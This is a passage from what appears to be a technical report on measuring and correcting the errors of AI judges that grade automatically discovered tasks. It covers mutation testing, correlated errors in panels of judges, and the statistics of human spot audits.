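Deliberately damaged solutions show whether a check is too loose. We change one thing in a correct answer, such as flipping a sign or leaving out a root, and the check should fail the result. We can also damage the check. Suppose we change `parsed` so that it only requires 1 to be among the numbers. All four verdicts in the table stay the same, so those submissions never tested whether the check requires both roots. Adding the submission "1" would test this, because the original check fails it and the damaged one passes it. Programmers call this *mutation testing*, and Yin and colleagues used it on the checks that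 served as their standard.

Reviewing solutions that passed the tests can reveal further gaps in the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks for training agents. A Claude model and a GPT model reviewed passing solutions without seeing the tests or the reference solution. When they found an input on which a solution failed, that input became a new test, as long as the reference solution and all the solutions not labelled false passes still passed. This produced 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Two of the researchers checked 15 false-pass labels without knowing the models' verdicts. One agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so some of the labels may be wrong.

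#### Judges that can run code

ACD's judge only reads. A judge that could also run Python could substitute both roots into the quadratic equation and confirm that they give zero. It could also test a program by running it, which the judges in JudgeBench couldn't do.

OpenAI used such agents to audit SWE-bench Pro. The agents ran the tests, inspected the software and looked at how other models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks, while software engineers who reviewed the same suspicious tasks found 249. Compared with the engineers, the agents were weakest at finding tests that cover too little and so let wrong solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1 percent. OpenAI still concludes that benchmark flaws have become easier to find, because models can now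 inspect every task in a depth that used to be too expensive.

FrontierMath's errors were found in a similar way. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A human review followed before the June corrections.

Running code doesn't remove the need for judgement, because the judge still has to choose what to run and interpret the result. The models in *VerifierBench* could run code on many of the tasks but still wrote checks that rejected correct solutions.

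### What a checkable archive leaves out

If ACD kept only tasks with a reliable check, it would lose most of its storytelling, dialogue, humour and contract-drafting tasks, and nearly all of Claude Sonnet 3.5's invented-language tasks. Ordinary benchmarks cover these areas least, so covering them is a large part of the reason to use automated discovery.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a self-play system, one model trains by proposing and solving its own tasks, and a computer runs code to validate each task and produce the answer key. If a task asks what a program returns for a given input, running the program gives the answer, so the key doesn't depend on a judge or author who could get it wrong. But as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the system trains on only three families of coding tasks, so it could not discover that a model is bad at giving directions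 or good at imitating a poet.

Requiring a known correct solution to test each check narrows the archive further, because it excludes tasks that neither the scientist nor the second solver can do. Those tasks are the most informative about a strong subject. The scientist can sometimes avoid this by starting from the answer. For example, it can multiply two primes and ask for the factors, or encrypt a message and ask the subject to decipher it. This works for puzzles with a hidden answer, but not for tasks like finding the best argument against a proposal.

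A scientist model that has to write checkable tasks may also replace an ability with something easier to measure. For example, code can confirm that a story has 200 words and three paragraphs. If the archive lists a pass on that check as a success at creative writing, it mislabels a correct result. AC/DC's mix of code and a judge is less misleading, but the part the judge grades is still subject to the judge's errors.

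ACD could also keep both kinds of task and record in the archive whether code or the judge gave each verdict. The judge could grade the checkable tasks too. Where the checks are well tested, its disagreements with the code would make it easy to estimate its false pass and false fail rates for each subject. Those estimates would apply to calculations and puzzles, but the judge's error rates on stories and contracts could be quite different.

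## Does a panel of several judges do better than one?

A panel usually grades better than its average member, but often no better than its best one, because language models share many of their mistakes. In one test, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. A panel could still improve on ACD's single judge, partly because nobody knows which model will be best at judging tasks that don't exist yet.

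### The case for voting

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Suppose each judge is right more than half the time and the judges' errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than a typical member, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the panel grows. If three judges are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right with probability

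$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

With nine such judges, the figure is 90 percent.

As with ACD's five attempts, voting makes the results worse when most of the votes are wrong, so a panel doesn't help on questions that are too hard for most of its judges.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made panels popular for grading language models. Their panel had three small models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer, and the majority decided. The table shows agreement (kappa) with human graders on three sets of factual questions:

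| Question set | GPT-4 alone | Best small judge alone | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues' panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less. But GPT-4 was oddly weak at this task, and a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel barely beat the best small judge on two sets and lost to it on the third. Verga and colleagues didn't test panels on mathematics or reasoning.

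### Nine judges, two effective votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether judges' errors are independent. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their main task was language inference, in which a model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The study used three datasets of 1,000 items each. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

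For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same items. The average correlation, $\varphi$, was 0.391 on the main dataset.

We can convert this figure into a number of votes. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance $\sigma^2\,[1 + (k-1)\varphi]/k$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of *effective votes*:

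$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18$$

If the correlation stays the same, adding judges can never raise this figure above $1/\varphi$, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. The last column estimates how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had made errors at the same rates but independently:

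| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main dataset) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the main dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The judges voted unanimously on 319 items. They were right on 90.9 percent of these and chose the same wrong label on the other 29.

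Choosing judges from different families helped little. The two most similar judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

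More complex ways of counting votes didn't help much either. Kohli tried weighting each judge by its accuracy and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Across the four datasets, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

### Larger and newer panels

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three language-inference datasets. Most of the models were much newer, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. By the same measure, the 32 judges together had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

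Choosing different members worked better than adding more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing one or two of them. On all three datasets and a fourth about toxic comments, a replacement panel raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of diversity by 25 to 56 percent. The removed models ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge adds little if it gives the same verdicts as another strong judge. But the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

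The strongest models seem to have especially similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 RewardBench pairs and 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses:

| Panel | RewardBench: effective votes | RewardBench: majority right | PKU-SafeRLHF: effective votes | PKU-SafeRLHF: majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
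| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Those six and five small open-weight models | 3.83 | 91.5% | 3.11 | 71.3% |

Adding weaker judges to the six-model panel roughly doubled its effective votes and made it more accurate. On RewardBench, though, the panel of three strong models was still the most accurate of the three panels, despite having the fewest effective votes.

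The number of effective votes measures only how independent the judges' errors are. Suppose we add two judges that toss coins to the first panel in the table. Their errors have no correlation with anyone's, so the average correlation falls from 0.56 to 0.168 and the effective votes rise from 1.41 to $5/(1 + 4 \times 0.168) = 2.99$, even though the coin tosses carry no information about the answers. A high number of effective votes is therefore useful only if the judges are also accurate.

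#### Why strong models err together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for patterns in the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each had picked a wrong option at random.

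Models from the same developer agreed on wrong options 2.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect. In the regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On a second dataset, with 349 open-weight models, sharing a developer had a larger effect than accuracy (6.6 points against about 5).

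These results fit Goel and colleagues' finding that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable. They also explain why a panel made up of every developer's best model can have few effective votes.

### Juries and debates

A panel also adds little when its judges have an answer key. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small models on 64,824 judgments about mathematics, science and general reasoning. They formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

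They also had three judges debate. The judges gave independent verdicts, then criticised each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. Every debate did worse than its strongest member alone. The best debate reached 87.04 percent, 0.77 points below its strongest member's score, and the best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member.

Debate removes whatever independence the judges had, because each verdict depends on the others. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a judge that was right can change its verdict after seeing a confident wrong one. A stronger model might resist this better, and judges have more to discuss when they score a story than when they check whether two numbers match. These results cover small judges and one form of debate, so other versions might still help.

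In at least one study, a large panel beat every one of its individual judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied labels for online shopping products, combined 21 judges, some of which were the same model with a different prompt. Because the judges' errors were correlated, their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so in this study a judge from a new family added more than another prompt for a model already on the panel.

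### What a panel is still good for

Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair, because identifying that member takes labelled items. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. On MNLI, the judges' average accuracy was 67.5 percent, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge chosen at random. GPT-4o, the model behind ACD's judge, scored only 64.6 percent. If a developer has no labelled items, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a poor judge.

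Panels may also reduce judges' preference for models from their own family, even when they can't correct factual errors. Suppose two unrelated judges pass the same 20 percent of a subject's wrong answers, while a third judge, from the subject's family, passes 30 percent. The unrelated judges always agree on these answers, so the third never changes the majority vote. The panel passes 20 percent, which removes the effect of the third judge's preference but leaves the errors the other two share.

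If the judges made their errors independently, the majority would pass 13.6 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 10.4 percent if the third judge had no family preference. The subject's bonus from that preference would shrink from 10 points to 3.2. Neither calculation applies if two of the three judges favour the subject.

Verga and colleagues found some evidence that a panel helps. When GPT-4 judged chat answers, it ranked another version of GPT-4 second, although that model was fourth according to human votes. The panel's ranking was closer to the human one. On HotpotQA, the panel's errors in estimating accuracy also varied less from one evaluated model to another, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. This smaller variation is useful for comparing two models.

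Disagreement between judges can also help people choose which items to check, since the majority is more likely to be wrong when the vote is split. On Kohli's main dataset, the majority was right on 63.1 percent of items with a split vote and 90.9 percent of items with a unanimous vote. But the votes can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. If five judges all give a story 8 out of 10, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it deserves an 8 or whether it deserves a 5 and all five judges were too generous. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that without outside evidence or further assumptions, a panel's own scores can't identify an error that all its members share.

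*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) tested a panel of seven judges on whether programs were correct. A clear majority protected well against failing correct programs but poorly against passing wrong ones. When the vote was close, the panel failed 33.7 percent of correct programs and passed 53.6 percent of wrong ones. When it wasn't close, the panel failed 7.5 percent of correct programs but still passed 39.1 percent of wrong ones.

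### Do these results apply to discovered tasks?

The figure of about two effective votes comes mainly from language inference, where the judges chose a label for a pair of statements, whereas judges in ACD grade another model's answer. Many of the labels were also disputed. Kohli took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so a judge could be marked wrong for choosing a label that nearly half of the human labellers chose.

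Disputed labels can make judges look less independent than they are. If a label is wrong and all nine judges choose the right one, the calculation counts nine simultaneous errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a reference score has this effect, because it looks like an error shared by every judge.

Noisy labels probably don't explain most of the correlation, though. Kohli's nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. RewardBench's labels also don't depend on a vote. Ten human labels per item amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes when measured against the same disputed majorities.

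For stories and dialogues, the closest evidence comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge on tasks that include essays and conversations. Three language models were given 84 of the items that the cheaper judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. All the judges may have followed the written criterion where the human label departed from it. Some of these "errors" may then be defensible verdicts, and the same could easily happen with ACD's vague criteria.

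Nobody has published the number of effective votes for a panel grading ACD's tasks. It could be lower than two for hard calculations without an answer key, if every judge finds the same wrong answer plausible. It could be higher for poems or jokes, where judges may have different tastes, but greater independence wouldn't necessarily make their verdicts better.

### Choosing a panel for ACD

ACD's panel should leave out models from the subject's family where possible, since they may favour the subject and are more likely to share its mistakes. It should also leave out models from the scientist's family, which may repeat the scientist's misreading of a task. In the run where Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote tasks for GPT-4o, this would have excluded Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and left, for example, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. If the remaining models are much weaker, the panel may lose more accuracy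 by excluding the strongest judges than it gains by reducing bias. People would need to label some answers to find out.

Those labelled answers should come from the archive itself, because error correlations on language inference may not carry over. Kohli's estimate of effective votes stabilised after about 200 items, but those judges were wrong about a third of the time. Judges that are wrong 5 percent of the time would each make only about ten errors on 200 items, too few to measure how often two of them err together. It also makes sense to calculate the correlation between judges' errors on wrong answers alone, because those are the ones a panel can falsely pass.

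A developer could use half of the labelled answers to choose the panel and the other half to compare it with the best single judge, so that the panel isn't tested on the same answers used to choose it. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring errors separately for each combination of judge and subject, since a judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself and underrate stronger ones. A panel chosen for GPT-4o's answers may therefore need another check before it grades Llama3-8B's.

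Three to five judges should be enough. With Kohli's average correlation of 0.391, three judges are worth 1.68 independent votes, five are worth 1.95 and nine are worth 2.18. Going from three judges to nine therefore triples the number of judges but adds only half an independent vote. The judges should also vote without seeing each other's verdicts.

The voting rule can then depend on which error matters more. Suppose three judges each pass 20 percent of wrong answers and fail 10 percent of right ones:

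| Passes needed | False passes, independent errors | False fails, independent errors | False passes, fully shared errors | False fails, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 20% | 10% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 20% | 10% |

Requiring a pass from only one of the three judges suits a search for dangerous abilities, and requiring a pass from all three suits abilities that people plan to rely on. But if the judges share all their errors, they give the same verdicts and the choice of rule makes no difference. Judges on a real panel will share some of their errors, so the rule will matter, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

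## How should humans spot-check the verdicts, and how many checks are enough?

In a *spot audit*, people grade a sample of the answers that the judge has already graded. They can use the audit to estimate how often the subject really succeeds across the whole archive, or to confirm a particular finding before reporting it. About 200 randomly chosen verdicts from an archive of ACD's size are enough to estimate the success rate to within 6 or 7 percentage points. To confirm findings, people have to review every one that they plan to report.

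Auditors can estimate the judge's overall error rate from a random sample, but if they check 200 of ACD's 1,330 task families, about 85 percent of the surprising results go unchecked. Checking only the surprising results would make the judge look worse than it is, because those results contain more grading errors than the rest of the archive.

### Correcting a reported success rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can work backwards from the success rate it reports. The judge passes most of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so

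$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - \text{false fail rate}) + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times \text{false pass rate}$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false pass rate}}{1 - \text{false fail rate} - \text{false pass rate}}$$

The invented judge from earlier passes 20 percent of wrong answers and fails 10 percent of right ones. If it reports a success rate of 27 percent, the true rate is $(0.27 - 0.20)/(1 - 0.10 - 0.20) = 0.10$, or 10 percent. The same formula can estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive on an imperfect test.

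The correction is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the false pass rate is 15 percent, the true success rate is 16 percent, but if it is 25 percent, the true success rate is only 3 percent. Assuming a false pass rate of 30 percent would give a negative success rate, which at least shows that something is wrong. The correction is even more sensitive with weaker judges, because the denominator shrinks towards zero as the sum of the two error rates approaches 100 percent.

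Error rates measured on easy tasks don't apply to hard ones. Suppose a judge fails 5 percent of right answers on all tasks, but passes 5 percent of wrong answers on easy tasks and 40 percent on hard ones. If the subject gets 30 percent of the hard tasks right, the judge passes 56.5 percent of its answers. Correcting this with the error rates from the easy tasks gives 57 percent, almost twice the true figure.

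Error rates can also change with the subject. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* describes an extreme case in which the judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and passes the answers that match its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, and two subjects are right on the same 80 plus some others. A subject that is right on 85 questions repeats the judge's mistakes on the other 15 and scores 95. A subject that is right on 95 scores 85, because the judge marks its 15 extra correct answers as wrong. The ranking is reversed, so an audit of one subject can't correct the results of another.

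### Combining the judge's verdicts with a human sample

We can avoid borrowed error rates by auditing a random sample from the archive itself. *Prediction-powered inference* combines that sample with the judge's verdicts on everything:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{judge's average on everything} + \text{average of (human} - \text{judge) on the sample}$$

Each verdict counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge has passed 70 percent of 1,330 tasks, and people audit 200 at random with these invented results:

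| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| Judge: fail | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 118 | 82 | 200 |

The sample contains 30 false passes and 8 false fails, so the average difference is $(8 - 30)/200 = -0.11$. The estimate is $0.70 - 0.11 = 0.59$.

The human labels alone also give 118 out of 200, or 59 percent. The judge's verdicts only make the estimate more precise. With the human labels alone, the 95 percent margin of error is

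$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{200}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7 points. For the combined estimate, we need the variance of the difference between the human and the judge, which is −1 for 30 answers, +1 for 8 and 0 for the rest:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{38/200 - 0.11^2}{200}} \approx 0.058$$

That is about 6 points. The judge's average adds no uncertainty here because the judge graded the whole archive. (Both margins would be about 8 percent smaller if we allowed for the fact that the sample is a sizeable part of the archive.)

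The combined method helps by correcting for an unlucky sample. If the 200 tasks had included 150 judge passes instead of the expected 140, they would probably have included too many right answers as well. The human labels alone would then give too high a figure, while the combined method would subtract the excess.

Auditors can do slightly better by treating passes and fails as separate groups. In the example, people accepted 110 of the 140 passes and 8 of the 60 fails. Weighting these by each group's share of the archive gives

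$$0.70 \times \frac{110}{140} + 0.30 \times \frac{8}{60} = 0.59$$

with a margin of 5.4 points. The adjusted version of prediction-powered inference in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* has the same margin here. It gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they follow the human labels less closely.

### Why the judge saves so few human labels

Even with the best weighting, the 200 human labels in the example are worth only about 317 labels without a judge. The limit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the human and judge verdicts. However many extra answers the judge grades, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

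$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

In the example $\rho^2$ is about 0.37, so the limit is about 1.6.

As mentioned earlier, a judge that is no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human labels needed, which corresponds to a factor of 2. The proof in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* assumes that:

- human and judge verdicts are both pass or fail
- people label a simple random sample
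- the method is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the tasks
- the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the subject succeeds.

The last condition doesn't hold in the example, where the judge agrees with people on 81 percent of answers and the subject succeeds on 59 percent. The smaller limit of 1.6 in that example comes from the correlation alone. The condition could easily hold for ACD, since the judge passed GPT-4o on 89.2 percent of the tasks it proposed, and the judge's agreement with people may well be lower than GPT-4o's true success rate.

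The two invented judges from the earlier discussion of F1 both scored 0.86, but they save very different amounts of human work. The one that graded mostly correct answers agreed with people 77 percent of the time, while the subject succeeded 80 percent of the time, so the theorem applies. Its squared correlation with the human verdicts is only 0.03, so it makes 100 human labels worth about 103. The other judge graded an even mix of right and wrong answers and makes 100 labels worth about 208. An F1 score, or even a high agreement rate, can't show how much human work a judge will save.

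A judge can save more human checks when verifying an answer is much easier than producing it, as with the roots of a quadratic equation, or when the judge is much stronger than the subject. In tests on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but not enough to exceed a factor of two when the subject was stronger than the judge.

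#### Newer ways to use the same labels

Human labels mostly go towards measuring the judge's errors. If the judge's two error rates were already known exactly, the 200 labels in the example would be as useful as about 620 labels without that knowledge, according to the formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026).

The judge's exact error rates are unknown, so Shen and colleagues use the human sample to set a plausible range for each. Their method, *constrained maximum likelihood*, then finds the success rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best explain all the verdicts. This lowered the average squared error by up to about 9 percent compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30 percent, mostly when there were few human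 labels. Since squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are like having up to about 10 and 43 percent more labels.

Fixing the ranges in the wrong place can bias the estimate, and more data won't remove that bias. The false fail rate matters most when the subject rarely fails. If the subject is right 90 percent of the time, a small mistake in the false fail rate distorts the estimate nine times as much as an equal mistake in the false pass rate. The tests used toxic comments, unsafe chat answers and fairly old models, so the gains could differ for ACD's tasks.

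### How many verdicts to check, and which ones

The number of checks depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be. This table uses the error rates from the invented audit and gives the approximate number of human labels for each margin:

| Margin of error | Human labels alone | With the judge, simple correction | With the judge, passes and fails separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 93 | 68 | 59 |
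| 5 points | 372 | 273 | 234 |
| 3 points | 1,033 | 759 | 651 |

For an archive of only 1,330 families, the numbers in the last row fall to about 581, 483 and 437, because auditors would be checking much of the archive. Even so, going from 5 points to 3 roughly doubles the work, which is rarely worthwhile when the auditors' own mistakes could shift the result by more than 2 points.

Claims about a single type of task need many more checks. A random sample of 200 contains about eight families from each of ACD's 25 clusters, so human labels would give a margin of error of roughly 34 points for each cluster. To get within 10 points for every cluster, people would have to check around 850 of the 1,330 families. It makes more sense to audit a few important clusters, such as contract drafting, more heavily.

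The audit should also sample hard tasks separately, since the judge seems to be least reliable on them. If 330 of the 1,330 tasks are hard, a random sample of 200 contains about 50 of them. Auditing 100 hard tasks and 100 others instead would reduce the worst-case margin of error for hard tasks from about 14 points to 10, while widening the margin for the whole archive only from about 7 points to 8. Every task in the archive needs a difficulty rating before the audit so that the two groups can be weighted.

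Forgetting the weights can make an otherwise good audit misestimate the success rate. Suppose auditors in the earlier example check 100 passes and 100 fails. They would find about 79 right answers among the passes and 13 among the fails. Without weights, their estimate would be 92 out of 200, or 46 percent, although the true success rate is 59 percent.

#### What zero errors can show

If 100 random checks find no errors, we can be 95 percent confident that at most about 3 percent of all verdicts are wrong, which could still be 39 families in ACD's archive. This is because the chance of finding no errors is $(1-p)^{100}$ when a fraction $p$ of all verdicts is wrong, and that chance falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.03. For other numbers of clean checks, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, which gives 1 percent for 300. With one error in 100 checks, the upper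 bound is 4.7 percent, and with two it is 6.2 percent.

The 3 percent applies to all verdicts, not to the false pass rate. If only 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, the audit tested only 10 times whether the judge rejects wrong answers. A judge that rejected all 10 could still have a false pass rate of up to 26 percent. To show that the false pass rate is below 3 percent, auditors would need about 100 wrong answers, and the judge would have to have rejected all of them. If the subject is right 90 percent of the time, they would have to check roughly 1,000 random answers to find that many.

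Auditors can't shorten the spot-check by sampling only solutions the judge failed, because every false pass is among those it passed. They can add deliberately damaged solutions, like those used to test executable checks, but the judge's error rate on planted mistakes may differ from its rate on the subject model's own mistakes.

### Reviewing the findings that people will report

ACD's automatic report can list up to six surprising results for each of 25 clusters, or 150 in total. Reviewing them all at 15 minutes each would take under 40 hours, which is manageable, and would check the results that readers are most likely to remember.

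One human review may not be enough. In the earlier example of a surprising success, a pass from the hypothetical judge left only a 33 percent chance that the answer was right. Suppose a human reviewer passes 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, independently of the judge. If the reviewer also passes the answer, the odds that it is right rise from 1:2 to 19:2, or about 90 percent, so about one in ten such findings would still be false. A pass from a second, equally accurate reviewer would raise the probability to over 99 percent, but only if the two reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes.

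The reviewer needs to examine the task as well as the answer, because it is otherwise easy to miss a flaw like the contradictory views in ACD's spatial reasoning task. It helps to solve the task before reading the subject's answer, then read the scoring code and look at all five attempts. If the subject failed, the reviewer can fix any ambiguity in the instructions and run the task again. If it succeeded, a few new variations can show whether it has a general ability or got lucky once.

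For dangerous abilities, auditors should also sample the *fails* on relevant tasks, in case the judge missed an ability.

### Who should do the checking

Auditors should grade each answer without knowing the judge's verdict or which model wrote the answer. People often approve grades they wouldn't have assigned on their own, so if auditors see a pass with a plausible rationale, the audit may measure how persuasive that rationale is.

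Auditors also need to know more about the subject than the judge does, or at least have good reference material. RAND, an American research institute, found that its best automated grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, and in some cases better, so such non-experts would add little as auditors. The formulas above treat the human label as the truth, so if the auditors pass 15 percent of wrong answers, the "corrected" success rate will include those errors.

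Time matters as much as expertise, and auditors need far more than the one minute per task in ACD's survey. At 15 minutes per task, auditing 200 tasks takes 50 hours if the auditor grades one answer per task, and longer if they check the recorded outcome of all five attempts.

With a limited budget, checking more tasks once is usually better than checking fewer tasks twice. Li and colleagues cite work showing that large budgets can favour labelling more items, under particular assumptions. But a second auditor should still grade some of the tasks, perhaps 50 of the 200, to measure how much the auditors agree. Auditors may also disagree because an instruction has more than one reasonable interpretation, in which case rewriting the task is more useful than getting a third opinion.

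#### Guidance from the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a statistical framework for checking automated graders. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, have a human and a model grade the same 100 answers, then fit a regression to both sets of scores. For ACD's pass-or-fail verdicts, it could look like this:

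$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})} = \text{baseline} + \text{grader} + \text{subject} + (\text{grader} \times \text{subject}) + \text{task}$$

The grader term measures whether the judge is more lenient than the auditor. The grader-by-subject term measures whether the judge is especially lenient towards one subject, and estimating it requires answers from at least two subjects. The task term accounts for differences in task difficulty. Researchers can also add answer length to test whether the judge rewards long answers.

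The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each term instead of a single number. The range helps distinguish a judge that is known to be fair from one that nobody has tested enough. Dubois and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. A common choice is 0.18 on the log-odds scale used here, which is about 4.5 percentage points when the pass rate is near 50 percent. The judge counts as equivalent to the human only if the entire plausible range lies within that limit.

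The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that the same analysis can assess the judge and answer the main research question. This suits ACD, where researchers audit the judge only to learn about the subject. The framework is a research method, not an official standard, and all its worked examples use simulated data, so it doesn't provide typical error rates for real judges.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

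Auditors could also concentrate on the verdicts the judge is least confident about. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a version of this for judges that choose the better of two answers. A cheap judge looks at each pair first. If it isn't confident enough, a stronger judge takes over, and if the strongest judge isn't confident either, the pair gets no verdict.

The method needs a good measure of confidence, but the confidence the judges stated was far too high. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge up to five times, with different examples of human preferences each time, and used the agreement among its verdicts to measure confidence. This halved GPT-4's calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and how often people agreed with it.

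They then used about 500 human labels to set the confidence thresholds. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it step by step as long as an upper bound on the disagreement rate stayed below a chosen limit. This is the same kind of bound as the one for 100 clean checks. If the new answers come from the same source as the labelled ones, the judges' disagreement rate will stay within the limit with a chosen probability, here 90 percent.

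On a set of real chat conversations, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78 percent of the time. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the cascade of judges gave a verdict on 63.2 percent of the pairs and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data. It used GPT-4 for only 17.5 percent of its verdicts. The guarantee also held when the labelled answers and the new ones came from different models.

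With the same coverage, people would have to review about 490 of ACD's 1,330 families, more than twice as many as in the random audit of 200. At 85 percent agreement, 126 of the other 840 verdicts could still be wrong, and the guarantee covers only their average quality, not any single finding. A stricter target would reduce the errors but require people to review more families.

The results may also be less favourable for questions of fact. In the chat study, the judges tended to abstain on pairs that people also disagreed about, so their confidence partly reflected how much the choice was a matter of taste. A judge that makes the same calculation mistake as the subject may be confident but wrong. The method assumes that judges disagree with people less often as their confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) says this assumption can fail in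 practice and proposes training a separate model to estimate the judge's confidence.

Dropping the uncertain cases could also distort the measured success rate. Suppose the subject succeeds on 90 percent of the tasks with confident verdicts and 40 percent of the rest. If the judge is confident about 63 percent of the tasks, the true success rate is about 72 percent, but the rate without the uncertain tasks would be 90 percent even if every remaining verdict were correct. People therefore need to grade the uncertain tasks, or a random sample of them, and weight each group's success rate by its share of the archive. They also need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because mistakes there would otherwise go unnoticed.
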